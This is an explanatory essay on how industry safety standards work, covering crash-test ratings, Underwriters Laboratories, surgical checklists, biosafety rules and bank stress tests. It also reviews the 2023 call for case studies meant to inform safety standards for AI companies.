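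No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened in a Bangladeshi garment factory since. This is encouraging, but disasters that large were also rare before the Accord, so we can't tell from their absence how many lives it saved. The repairs are better evidence, because unlocking a stairwell door makes a factory safer even if a fire never breaks out.

The Accord's inspections also had gaps. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. The inspections did not cover boilers at the time. The Accord began work on boiler safety afterwards, more than a century after Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules.

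The agreement did not cover factories that supplied only other brands or the local market, and it also left out many small subcontractors. Factory owners complained that they had to pay for most of the repairs while brands kept pressing them for lower prices. The agreement required brands to make sure that repairs were financially feasible, but it did not require them to pay factories more for clothing.

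Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government also objected to foreign companies and unions policing the country's factories. In 2020 a new council run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions took over the inspections. Local control may make the system last longer, but labour campaigners worry that the council will be slower to punish factories whose owners help to run it. In 2023 the brands and unions extended the Accord to Pakistan, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire.

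## What do buyers, insurers and the people who write a standard contribute?

Bangladeshi factory owners unlocked their fire exits because foreign clothing brands threatened to stop buying from them. American carmakers have redesigned many cars, though no contract required them to, because an organisation funded by insurers crash-tested the cars and published the results.

### Crash-test ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a non-profit funded entirely by US and Canadian car insurers, as IIHS (2025) told a congressional subcommittee. It can't keep a car off the market, but since 1995 it has crashed cars in tests that go beyond the federal standards and rated them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. According to its affiliate HLDI, it buys the cars from dealers like an ordinary customer, so a carmaker can't prepare a special one. For some models, IIHS instead verifies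 the carmaker's own test data.

The first test imitated a head-on crash between two similar cars at 40 mph, overlapping by 40% of their width. Most cars did badly at first, but eventually all earned good ratings. IIHS looked at the crashes that were still killing people in well-rated cars. Many involved only the front corner, where the impact often misses the rails that absorb most of the energy. In 2012 it added a test with a 25% overlap. Some cars that had won its top award earned a poor rating, and carmakers redesigned them, sometimes at significant cost, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts*. The carmakers reinforced the edges of the passenger compartment and changed how the airbags deployed.

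The best evidence that these ratings matter on real roads comes from head-on crashes between a car rated good and a car of the same type rated poor. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, cite a 2005 study by Farmer in which the driver of the car rated good had 74% lower odds of dying. Both drivers were in the same collision, so the result doesn't depend on which was more likely to crash. The sample was small, and the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 91%. When Farmer included other kinds of crashes, the reduction was 34%, which could have been chance.

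Later studies adjusted for differences such as the driver's age. In side crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal. The equivalent figures for the 2012 corner test were only 12%, 11% and 5%.

Schumacher and colleagues also estimated how many lives the ratings had saved. They compared deaths per registered vehicle between vehicles rated good and all others. Call the reduction E. If the share of vehicles rated good rises from G₀ to G, and D people die in a later year, then:

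lives saved that year = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

If there were 1,000 deaths, a good rating cut the risk of death by 20%, and the share of good ratings rose from 10% to 90%, the ratings saved about 195 lives. The estimated total for five tests from 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved.

This is probably too high, because the formula assumes that without IIHS's tests, no more cars would have become safe enough to earn good ratings. But federal standards were getting stricter, and the government published its own crash ratings. NHTSA has declined to estimate how many lives either ratings programme saved, except for the first few years of its own, because the improvements overlapped with others it had already counted. The estimate of E is also rough. For the driver's side of the corner test, it was 20% for people wearing belts and 25% for people without them, about twice the 12% in the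 study that adjusted for other differences. On the other hand, Schumacher and colleagues left out vehicles that IIHS never rated, some of which may have improved too.

IIHS (2026) values the lives saved at $538 billion and compares this with the $600 million it received from insurers, a return of nearly 900 to one. The comparison omits the cost of the redesigns, which carmakers and their customers paid. Americans bought roughly 400 million new cars and light trucks in those 26 years, so if the estimate of lives saved is right, the benefits exceeded the costs as long as the redesigns added less than about $1,300 to the cost of the average vehicle.

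### Cars that were safer on one side

The 2012 test struck only the driver's side. Toyota and some other carmakers strengthened that side first rather than wait years for a full redesign. IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one, the 2016 Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016).

The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor and the Nissan Rogue marginal, according to Fleet Management Weekly. Only these two had visible differences between their sides, so a buyer or an engineer couldn't have spotted the problem in the other four by looking. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was reasonable because every car in a crash has a driver, while the passenger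 seat is often empty. IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017.

Back seats had a similar problem. The 1995 test did not measure injuries there, and carmakers added airbags and better seat belts in the front but often not in the rear. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* cites a study of real crashes in which many back-seat passengers were hurt more severely than people in front. IIHS added a back-seat dummy to the test in 2022.

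A performance standard needs new tests as companies learn to pass the old ones. IIHS can add a test without asking a committee of carmakers to agree, whereas the commission that regulates medicine caps took 15 years to change its adult panel. The drawback, as The Autopian points out, is that organisations that run crash tests have a reason to keep inventing new ones.

It is unclear how much of the pressure on carmakers comes from buyers. The ratings are easy to act on, since buyers can compare two cars in a minute without knowing anything about engineering. But a bad rating hurts a carmaker only if customers act on it, or if the company fears they will. Campaigners have relied on a similar fear of bad publicity to get food companies to adopt farm animal standards.

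### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers had to pay when something went wrong, so they began testing products, just as HSB inspected boilers. In the early 1890s electric lighting was new, and insurers didn't know which equipment was likely to start a fire. They sent an engineer, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a small laboratory in the city with money from insurers' associations. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

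UL tested equipment such as wires, switches and fire doors, and turned its tests into written standards. Its inspectors visited factories to check that the products on sale matched the tested sample. Insurers and city electrical inspectors looked for the UL label, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for it.

As these fees grew, UL stopped needing the insurers' money. It then had the same conflict of interest as other certifiers, and manufacturers can now take many products to a competing laboratory. A lenient laboratory still risks losing the trust of inspectors and retailers, who can refuse its label. No one has a good estimate of how many fires UL prevented, because wiring, building codes and fire brigades improved over the same decades.

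### When insurance doesn't reward safety

Insurers were well placed to help prevent electrical fires because the fires were common enough for insurers to learn from claims, a laboratory could find many of the causes, and insurers paid for much of the damage. Where any of these conditions is missing, insurance gives companies less reason to be safe.

An insurer that can't observe how careful its customers are has to charge careful and careless customers similar prices. Car insurers, for example, have always known which model a customer drives, but until recently couldn't see how she drove it. Careful customers then pay too much and may buy less cover, and careless ones save nothing by becoming more careful. Inspections help only if an inspector can recognise the danger.

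Rare catastrophes are hard to price because there are few past claims. They can also bankrupt an insurer that has charged too little. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. Such government support keeps cover available, but it also gives the insurer less to lose if it misjudges the risk.

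Insurers also have little interest in harm that neither they nor their customers will pay for. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, which is an expected $1 million a year. If the factory's owner is a company worth only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. A safety system that costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 a year in expected damage but save the company only $25,000. An insurer that covers the company for $50 million would cut the premium by only about $25,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy the system.

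A law can require companies to carry more insurance, but the required amount is often low. Many American states require drivers to have only about $25,000 of coverage for injuring one person. The US government valued a life at $13.7 million in 2024, according to Schumacher and colleagues. Car insurers therefore pay for only a small part of the harm in many fatal crashes. They could still afford to support IIHS because crash tests are cheap and all the insurers share the cost.

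### How companies have misused standards committees

People who bear a risk but have no contract with the company may still be able to influence the standard. ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, requires them to let anyone directly and materially affected by a standard take part without joining the organisation or paying an unreasonable fee. For safety standards, it usually considers a voting committee balanced if no single interest, such as manufacturers, holds more than a third of the seats. Consensus requires more than a simple majority, and the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. Anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal to the standards body and then to ANSI, although ANSI judges only the procedure, not the technical decision.

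Under the one-third rule, manufacturers could hold at most eight seats on a committee of 24. But they can pay engineers to attend every meeting, while tenants or patients would have to attend in their own time. The other members may also rely on the manufacturers for data. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court, companies got around committee rules.

The first case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, a problem that had destroyed many steamboats. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold a version with a time delay and won an important customer in 1971.

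A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for HSB, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who was allowed to answer it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. His reply, on ASME's stationery, suggested that such a device would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

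The Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law, even though the men were volunteers and ASME had gained nothing from what they did. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to stop people from abusing its reputation. A balanced subcommittee would not have protected Hydrolevel, because the members never voted on the original reply.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the companies did get a vote on the standard, and they packed the meeting where it was held. The National Fire Protection Association writes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in more kinds of buildings. The association's members still had to approve it at their annual meeting.

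Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. Some were Allied employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got around the rules but had not broken them.

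The Supreme Court ruled that Allied could be sued for this under competition law. It accepted that private standards can benefit the public, but only if the process stops people with a financial interest from biasing it. The association's meeting was very open, which allowed the steel companies to fill it.

Neither case proves that anyone was less safe as a result. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, which is a real concern in a tall building, and a delay in cutting off a boiler's fuel could be dangerous too. But customers could learn little about either danger from the committees' decisions, because companies with money at stake had arranged for the answers they wanted. The courts were also slow. Hydrolevel waited more than ten years for the Supreme Court's ruling, and Indian Head waited eight.

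### The surgical checklist

Hospitals are a good place to study what users contribute to a standard, because surgeons and nurses work through safety checklists themselves. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, check that the patient has had antibiotics if needed, and count the sponges.

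In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and deaths fell by nearly half. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months after.

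| | Eight hospitals | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the Ontario figures are compatible with anything from no benefit from the checklist to a fall in deaths of nearly a fifth, but they rule out a halving. Even the small fall in the table, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

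Many experts blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a former surgeon who wrote an editorial about the study, argued that the checklist's main purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. He thought this takes training and support, which Ontario's hospitals did not get. He also admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists.

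Some evidence suggests he was right about how hospitals used checklists. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, but these figures came from a coordinator at each operation, often the nurse in the room. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, quoted a defender of checklists who said many people used them wrongly or ticked them off at the end of the operation. Healthy Debate (2015), a Canadian health policy site, reported concerns that staff sometimes did not use the checklist at all.

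The eight hospitals in the first study had much more help. Each had a local leader, a full-time data collector, and information about where its care was falling short. Researchers visited, and staff adjusted the checklist to fit how they worked. If this help was what saved lives, the study tested a whole programme, and Ontario copied only part of it.

Urbach and colleagues suspected that the first study had exaggerated the benefit, as before-and-after comparisons often do. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. They also noted that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so studies that count only patients with a completed checklist leave out many of the patients most likely to die. That problem probably didn't affect the first study, which enrolled every eligible patient in the chosen operating rooms.

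The results from individual hospitals are puzzling too. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff did all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could chance, or staff taking more care because researchers were studying them. At another hospital, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. It is easier to believe the checklist helped there, because antibiotics are known to prevent these infections.

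Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after they adopted it, and its hospitals already did many of the listed steps. In the first study, deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant either. Atul Gawande, who led the WHO project, raised other objections, including that three months was too short to see the benefit, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*.

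Randomised trials have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two of them. In a trial of 700 patients in India, deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not. In a larger Norwegian trial, complications fell, but the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff had not followed the checklist. Urbach and colleagues' point about emergencies applies to that exclusion.

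The first study's estimate is probably too high for a typical hospital in a rich country. A smaller benefit is plausible, especially where staff often miss basic steps.

### Does wider participation make a standard safer?

Scotland provides some evidence for Leape's view, because its hospitals introduced the checklist with local champions and continuing support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review, cites a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) that associated the checklist with a 36.6% fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so generally better hospital care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, and the study can't separate the effect of staff involvement from the effects of the programme's other measures.

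Other research measures whether people use a checklist. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* reviewed earlier studies and found that hospitals were more successful at keeping checklists in use when clinicians led the work and adapted the list to their own needs. At a hospital described in *Impact of surgical checklists on the time of surgical processes*, manager nurses had designed most of the checklists with little input from surgeons or anaesthetists, and staff often left them incomplete. The researchers suspected that the two were connected but did not test this. Using a checklist more often makes patients safer only if the items on it work.

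There is even less evidence about people who help to write a standard than about those who help to introduce one. With medicine caps, adding older people to the test panel changed what manufacturers could sell. Those people influenced the standard by struggling with the caps, without sitting on a committee.

The IIHS crash tests show that a standard can work without the agreement of the companies it affects. Carmakers had no vote on the tests but redesigned their cars anyway. A committee that needed their consent might have chosen an easier test. The federal roof standard of 2009 suggests this, since a car that only just met it would have earned a low "marginal" rating from IIHS, although regulators also have to consider costs that IIHS can ignore.

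Researchers could test the value of participation by giving many hospitals the same checklist and randomly choosing which ones let staff adapt it and lead its introduction. They would need to compare deaths and complications as well as completed forms. Without such a test, supporters of any failed checklist can claim that staff weren't involved enough, and nobody can show that they are wrong.

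## What did the 2023 call for case studies ask for, and what did it produce?

When people began drafting safety standards for AI companies in 2023, they had no randomised trials and hardly any earlier AI standards to compare. Other industries had plenty of experience with standards, good and bad. On 26 May 2023, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), posted an offer on an online forum to pay people to write up that experience.

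### How a voluntary AI standard might become law

In Karnofsky's rough model of how an AI standard could spread, somebody publishes guidelines, perhaps a government agency, a non-profit or an industry association. Under a typical guideline, a company would test whether its AI system has a certain dangerous capability and, if it does, hold the system back until certain safeguards are in place. A weaker standard might only require companies to assess the risks and disclose what they find.

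He thought companies would be more likely to sign up for a standard that was both protective and practical. A protective standard significantly reduces important risks when companies follow it, and a practical one doesn't hurt their business more than is clearly necessary. Banning every new model might be very protective but would be impractical. A standard that only required companies to publish an email address for safety complaints would be practical, but it would protect almost nobody.

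Some companies might sign up because they agreed with the guidelines. Others might want the publicity, or do it because important employees, customers or investors wanted them to. A company afraid of losing ground to a careless rival might sign hoping the rival would follow. One that expected regulation might want lawmakers to start from a standard it could accept.

Once a company had publicly committed to the standard, backing out would look bad. Those who wrote it could then revise it and enforce it more strictly, and national or even international regulation might follow.

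Boiler standards followed part of this path, beginning as an engineering society's code and later becoming state law. The weakest step in the model is from promise to compliance. Every member of Responsible Care promised to follow its codes, yet members' emissions fell no faster than those of other chemical companies. At first, only the fear of embarrassment would make an AI company keep its promise, and that works only if outsiders can find out when the company breaks it.

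Karnofsky hoped that studying other industries would let people "speedrun" the process, a video-game term for finishing as fast as possible. Reading about other people's mistakes can save years of repeating them, but it does less to shorten the time that companies and governments need to agree on the text of a standard.

### The terms of the offer

The default was up to 50 hours of work per study at $75 an hour or more, so a full 50-hour study would cost at least $3,750. Karnofsky picked the projects and recommended them to Open Philanthropy for funding. Applicants didn't have to be experts. He expected them to read, talk to people who knew the subject, and write 10 to 50 pages, with the main points in the first few.

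He wanted high-stakes standards, such as those for airlines, nuclear plants and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. He also wanted cases where it takes knowledge and creativity to work out how dangerous something is, and where auditors don't simply trust the company. Under SA8000, one standard he mentioned, auditors are supposed to hold off-site interviews with trade unions and dismissed workers. He looked for standards with conditional rules too, because he expected AI standards to need stricter safeguards for a system that strongly shows a dangerous property than for one that shows it weakly.

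He required cases in which companies had adopted the standard at least partly to show social responsibility, because he doubted that the profit motive alone would protect anyone from a global catastrophe. He preferred cases similar to AI and was especially interested in voluntary standards that later shaped regulation. He asked for failures as well as successes, suggesting credit ratings as an example.

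Each study was supposed to start by explaining exactly how the standard works, then answer as many of his questions as possible. He asked who writes and revises the standard, how much say companies, campaigners and neutral experts have, and whether it came before or after the harm it was meant to prevent. He also asked who does the audits, how much they can see, and how they avoid being fooled. Other questions covered how many companies comply, why, at what cost, and what happens to those that stop.

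Only a few of the questions were about whether the standard achieved its purpose, and those were the hardest to answer. A careful amateur can find out in 50 hours who inspects a laboratory and how often, but economists with years of data still disagree about how many lives seat belt laws save.

Karnofsky recommended language models as research tools, with a warning. One model had claimed that the top biosafety level for laboratories originated at the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and an expert he asked was fairly sure this was false. A reader then checked the conference's summary statement and found that it had recommended four levels of containment, much like today's, so the model may have been at least partly right. Karnofsky had also heard that some regulators go to work every day inside the financial companies they supervise, but he couldn't confirm it and decided it was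 probably wrong. American bank regulators have long kept resident examiners at the largest banks. These are minor points, but they show how easily someone working quickly in an unfamiliar field can make mistakes, even with an expert's help.

### Farm animals

Karnofsky wrote the first study himself, on farm animal welfare. He had known very little about the subject and based the study on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants in that area.

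Some of the many competing welfare standards describe what nearly every farm already does, while independent non-profits run stricter ones that fewer farms join. People revising a standard usually try to keep about as many participants as they have, so the first version limits how much later versions change. For example, when a standard covers 90% of egg producers because it requires little, the people revising it will hesitate to double the space for each hen if half the producers would leave. Anyone who wants a stricter rule may do better to start a rival standard. IIHS avoided this problem with its crash tests because carmakers had never joined and so couldn't leave.

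Bollard also thought that activists, including those who protest outside and don't help write standards, had played an important part in a wave of company promises over the previous decade. He knew the field well, but his job was to fund such groups, so he had some reason to think highly of them.

His third piece of advice was to hold "listening meetings" with companies before a draft gets too far along, so that they feel included and can raise problems early. Karnofsky passed this on to people working on AI standards. The advice conflicts slightly with the point about anchors, because if the first draft is the hardest version to change later, companies consulted before that draft exists can influence the standard when their influence matters most.

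He recognised that farm animal welfare also wasn't a close match for what he was looking for. An auditor can measure a cage, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure what an AI system could do if misused.

### Forty studies

The results came out on 20 June 2024. Karnofsky (2024), in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, wrote that the call had led to "several dozen" studies he found informative, and he published a list of those whose authors had agreed to share them. It has 40 entries:

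| Field | Studies | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, biology and chemistry | 8 | Drug development, research ethics boards, dangerous pathogens, Responsible Care |
| Nuclear | 6 | Reactor safety, liability for accidents, inspections to stop the spread of weapons |
| Finance | 5 | Bank capital, stress tests, climate risk, PCI DSS |
| Aviation | 4 | The FAA, IOSA |
| Computer security | 2 | NIST's cybersecurity framework, ISO's information security standards |
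| Environment | 2 | Forestry, the EU's environmental management scheme |
| Miscellaneous | 13 | Crash tests, advertising, eco-labels, doping in boxing, the Apollo 11 quarantine |

Moritz von Knebel wrote six of the studies and Kevin Frazier wrote three. Rose Hadshar, Brian Edwards and David Mathers wrote two each, and Morgan Simpson and Robert Trager wrote two together. The other 23 each came from a different author or team. Two studies cover the FAA and two cover international banking rules. A few aren't really about standards, such as one on the physics laboratory CERN and another on how to withdraw an AI model after its release. The studies cover little software, even though the project preferred cases similar to AI.

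Karnofsky had hoped to write up his reflections after reading everything. This took so long that he published the list by itself in June 2024, and he doesn't appear to have published a synthesis since.

Several AI companies had already made safety commitments by the time the list came out in June 2024. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. If Bollard was right about first drafts, the public list came out after the period when it could have made the most difference. Some of the findings may have privately reached the people drafting those policies, as Bollard's advice had.

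### Laboratories in Canada and the United States

*A case study of regulation done well?* (Hadshar, 2023) examines Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which dates from 2009 and came fully into force in 2015. Hadshar spent about 16 hours on the study, relying mostly on government documents and a conversation with an official at the Centre for Biosecurity, which enforces the Act.

A laboratory needs a licence to work with the pathogens and toxins the Act covers. It must also have a qualified safety officer and report accidents to the government. Before a scientist works with a microbe that isn't in the government's database, someone has to assess its risk, which reduces the harm from gaps in the database. Researchers must also give notice before doing anything that would make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

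Hadshar believed that the system was quite effective compared with others, and gave this a 75% probability, by which she meant the chance that she would still believe it after another 40 hours of work. That is different from the chance that it is true, because if she was wrong, more research in the same government documents might not have revealed the error.

One of Hadshar's main reasons was that compliance seemed very high. In 2021–22, 98% of compliance issues were resolved on time. There had been only one prosecution since 2009, and no laboratory had lost its licence. But the 98% is a share of known problems, so a country whose laboratories broke the rules every month would score 100% if they fixed each problem promptly. She noticed this, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that the system rewards fixing failures more than avoiding them. That matters because a fix comes too late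 once a pandemic virus has escaped.

The accident figures are a little more informative. About 5% of licence holders have an accidental exposure each year, and the rate of resulting infections is about 0.5%. Exposures stayed roughly level while the number of licences grew a lot, which weakly suggests that laboratories became safer, but there are no figures from before the Act for comparison. Laboratories that handle moderate-risk pathogens account for a disproportionate number of exposures, but inspectors visit them only about once every eight years, compared with every year for laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

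The rules looked cheap. In the Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014), the government estimated that about 8,500 laboratories would together pay $2.41 million in the first year, or roughly $280 each, and that running the programme would cost the government $6.82 million. Officials calculated that an outbreak like SARS would do more than 200 times as much damage as the rules cost in a year, and argued that the rules would therefore pay for themselves if they cut the annual risk of such an outbreak by 0.5%.

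If the damage from such an outbreak were 200 times the cost of the rules, the rules would have to cut the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point to break even, for example from 1% to 0.5%. If laboratories had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one each year, the rules would not break even on this benefit even if they removed the risk completely. They might still be worth having, because an outbreak could be much worse than SARS.

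The American equivalent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied it in *Catching bugs*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They interviewed three former officials who had worked with the programme as inspectors, two of whom also reviewed the report. This probably improved its accuracy, but former inspectors may be inclined to think that inspections work.

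They concluded that the programme had probably reduced risk. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, it had suspended or revoked about ten organisations' permission to use these pathogens. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments.

The two studies use opposite facts to support the same conclusion. Hadshar took the absence of revoked licences in Canada as a sign that laboratories were complying. Anderson-Samways and Acharya took the suspensions and revocations in the United States as a sign that the programme was stopping dangerous work. Either could be right, but we can learn little about a regulator from the number of licences it revokes unless we know how many laboratories deserved to lose theirs.

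The American study is more useful on what the programme misses. The programme's inspectors use standard checklists for a fixed list of pathogens. Checklists are clear and suit known dangers, but somebody could engineer a pathogen more dangerous than anything on the list. The United States had separate rules for some research of this kind, but they applied only to organisations with federal funding. Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred Canada's approach, which combines a list with an assessment of each new risk, and recommended something similar for AI. They thought developers might also have to slow down or pause until people can assess AI risks more reliably.

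The case study is unusually open about where its lessons came from. It says that some were ideas AI experts already had good reason to favour, such as licensing, and that the programme happened to provide a model for them. These ideas may be good, but the case study adds little evidence for them.

More recent reports on the programme are mixed. In its 2024 annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program, assessing its own work as regulator, found that registered laboratories were complying overall and that none of the year's few incidents posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025) still described gaps and suggested ways to address them in *Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

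Both case studies praise the Canadian system, but they aren't independent evidence for it because both cite the same article in *Science* in support. Hadshar also cites the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which put Canada joint first for biosafety. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* begins its key findings with the same index. But the index ranked the United States ahead of Canada on biosecurity, partly because Canada doesn't require drug tests and psychological checks for staff who work with dangerous pathogens. Which country looks better depends on whether the main concern is theft by staff or microbes that haven't been listed.

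### Bank capital and stress tests

The Basel Accords are international rules on how much capital (money from its owners) a bank needs to absorb losses. They are a good example of the conditional rules Karnofsky wanted to learn about. Under the first accord, in 1988, a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to an ordinary company but only $4 for a $100 mortgage, because mortgages seemed less risky.

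One of the collection's two Basel studies took about six weeks. It traces the rules to the 1974 failure of Herstatt, a German bank, after which central bankers from the main financial powers formed a committee. The committee produced its first accord 14 years later. More than 100 jurisdictions have now adopted the rules to some degree, though the committee's members come from only 28. The author credits constant consultation, pressure from markets and the United States, and a willingness to start with something simple and improve it.

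The same author was not keen on copying Basel for AI any time soon. Bankers had agreed that a banking crisis would be terrible and knew what one looked like, while people still disagreed about the dangers of AI. Voluntary standards could be useful in the meantime by building up the people and organisations that a later standard would need.

The 100 jurisdictions are weaker evidence of success than they seem. Researchers at Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme describe "mock compliance", in which a country formally adopts the rules but doesn't put them into practice. Regulators may want protection from a crisis, but politicians may care more about attracting foreign investors, and banks about looking respectable abroad. Rules on paper may be enough for those purposes. Basel II also failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, which came four years after its publication, though some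 countries, including the United States, had hardly begun to apply it.

An anonymous contributor wrote about stress tests, which central banks used much more after 2008. A regulator imagines a disaster, such as 10% unemployment and a stock market crash, and calculates whether each bank would survive it. A bank that would fail may have to raise money or pay its shareholders less.

The study's most instructive example is an earlier, failed test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed home loans. A separate American regulator ran the test before 2008. Both companies passed easily, then needed $191 billion of public money. The regulator had never updated its model, perhaps because the law made it tell the companies about any changes. The model's worst scenario had house prices falling by 13%, but they fell by 18%.

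The author concluded that regulators should keep the details of such tests secret, and that people who test AI systems should do the same, so that companies can't design a product to pass. The study also claims that the Federal Reserve keeps both its models and its scenarios from the banks. But Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, part of a separate Microsoft series, explains that the regulator typically gives banks the scenarios, collects their data and runs its own model. The lesson still holds in a weaker form, because a bank can know the scenarios in advance without knowing exactly how the regulator will assess it.

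Bank share prices moved unusually when regulators announced the test results, which is some evidence that the tests provide real information. The author admitted that it is harder to tell whether the tests prevent crises, because crises are so rare.

### Ethics boards, eco-labels and the Moon

Karnofsky had suggested institutional review boards because they examine research before it starts. In the United States, scientists usually need approval from one of these committees, often at their own university or hospital, before experimenting on people. Congress established the system in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the collection's study of the boards.

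A board can expect much more blame for approving an experiment that hurts someone than for delaying a useful one, because the patients who might have benefited will never know. IFP, a Washington think tank whose report isn't part of the collection, argues that many boards now tend to put procedure ahead of ethical judgement. It found cases in which boards had delayed important research by more than a year, including one delay of two and a half years. These cases don't show how long a typical review takes, but they do suggest that a standard can become less practical over the years without protecting anyone better, which a single assessment at the start would miss.

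Green Seal and SCS both started in 1989 as the first American organisations to award environmental labels to products. According to *Green Seal and SCS* (Stewart, 2023), they hoped to influence shoppers, who had told pollsters they would pay more for greener products. Neither label had much effect on what people bought. During the 1990s both organisations turned instead to large buyers, such as companies and government agencies. Green Seal's certification didn't become popular until the late 2000s, when these buyers' purchasing policies created demand for it.

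In 2018 Green Seal typically charged $3,500 to $10,000 to evaluate a product for certification, and about the same each year afterwards. The manufacturing changes needed for certification could add nothing to the cost of making a product or as much as 50%. In the mid-1990s a large industry group lobbied the World Trade Organization to restrict the labels. Green Seal and its allies mostly blocked this, but Stewart thinks the fight may have taken time away from Green Seal's other work.

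The two organisations gained influence from starting early, not from their sales. Both helped to develop ISO's family of environmental standards, and the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends both organisations' standards to federal buyers. Each has now certified tens of thousands of products. Those totals don't measure how much pollution the labels prevented, because a manufacturer whose floor cleaner was already mild could get a label without changing it.

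Georgia Ray's study covers the Apollo 11 quarantine, which was meant to protect against a danger nobody had ever seen. In the 1960s scientists thought it very unlikely, but possible, that the Moon had microbes that could harm life on Earth. NASA built a special laboratory in Houston, isolated the astronauts for 21 days, and exposed mice, plants and other organisms to lunar dust.

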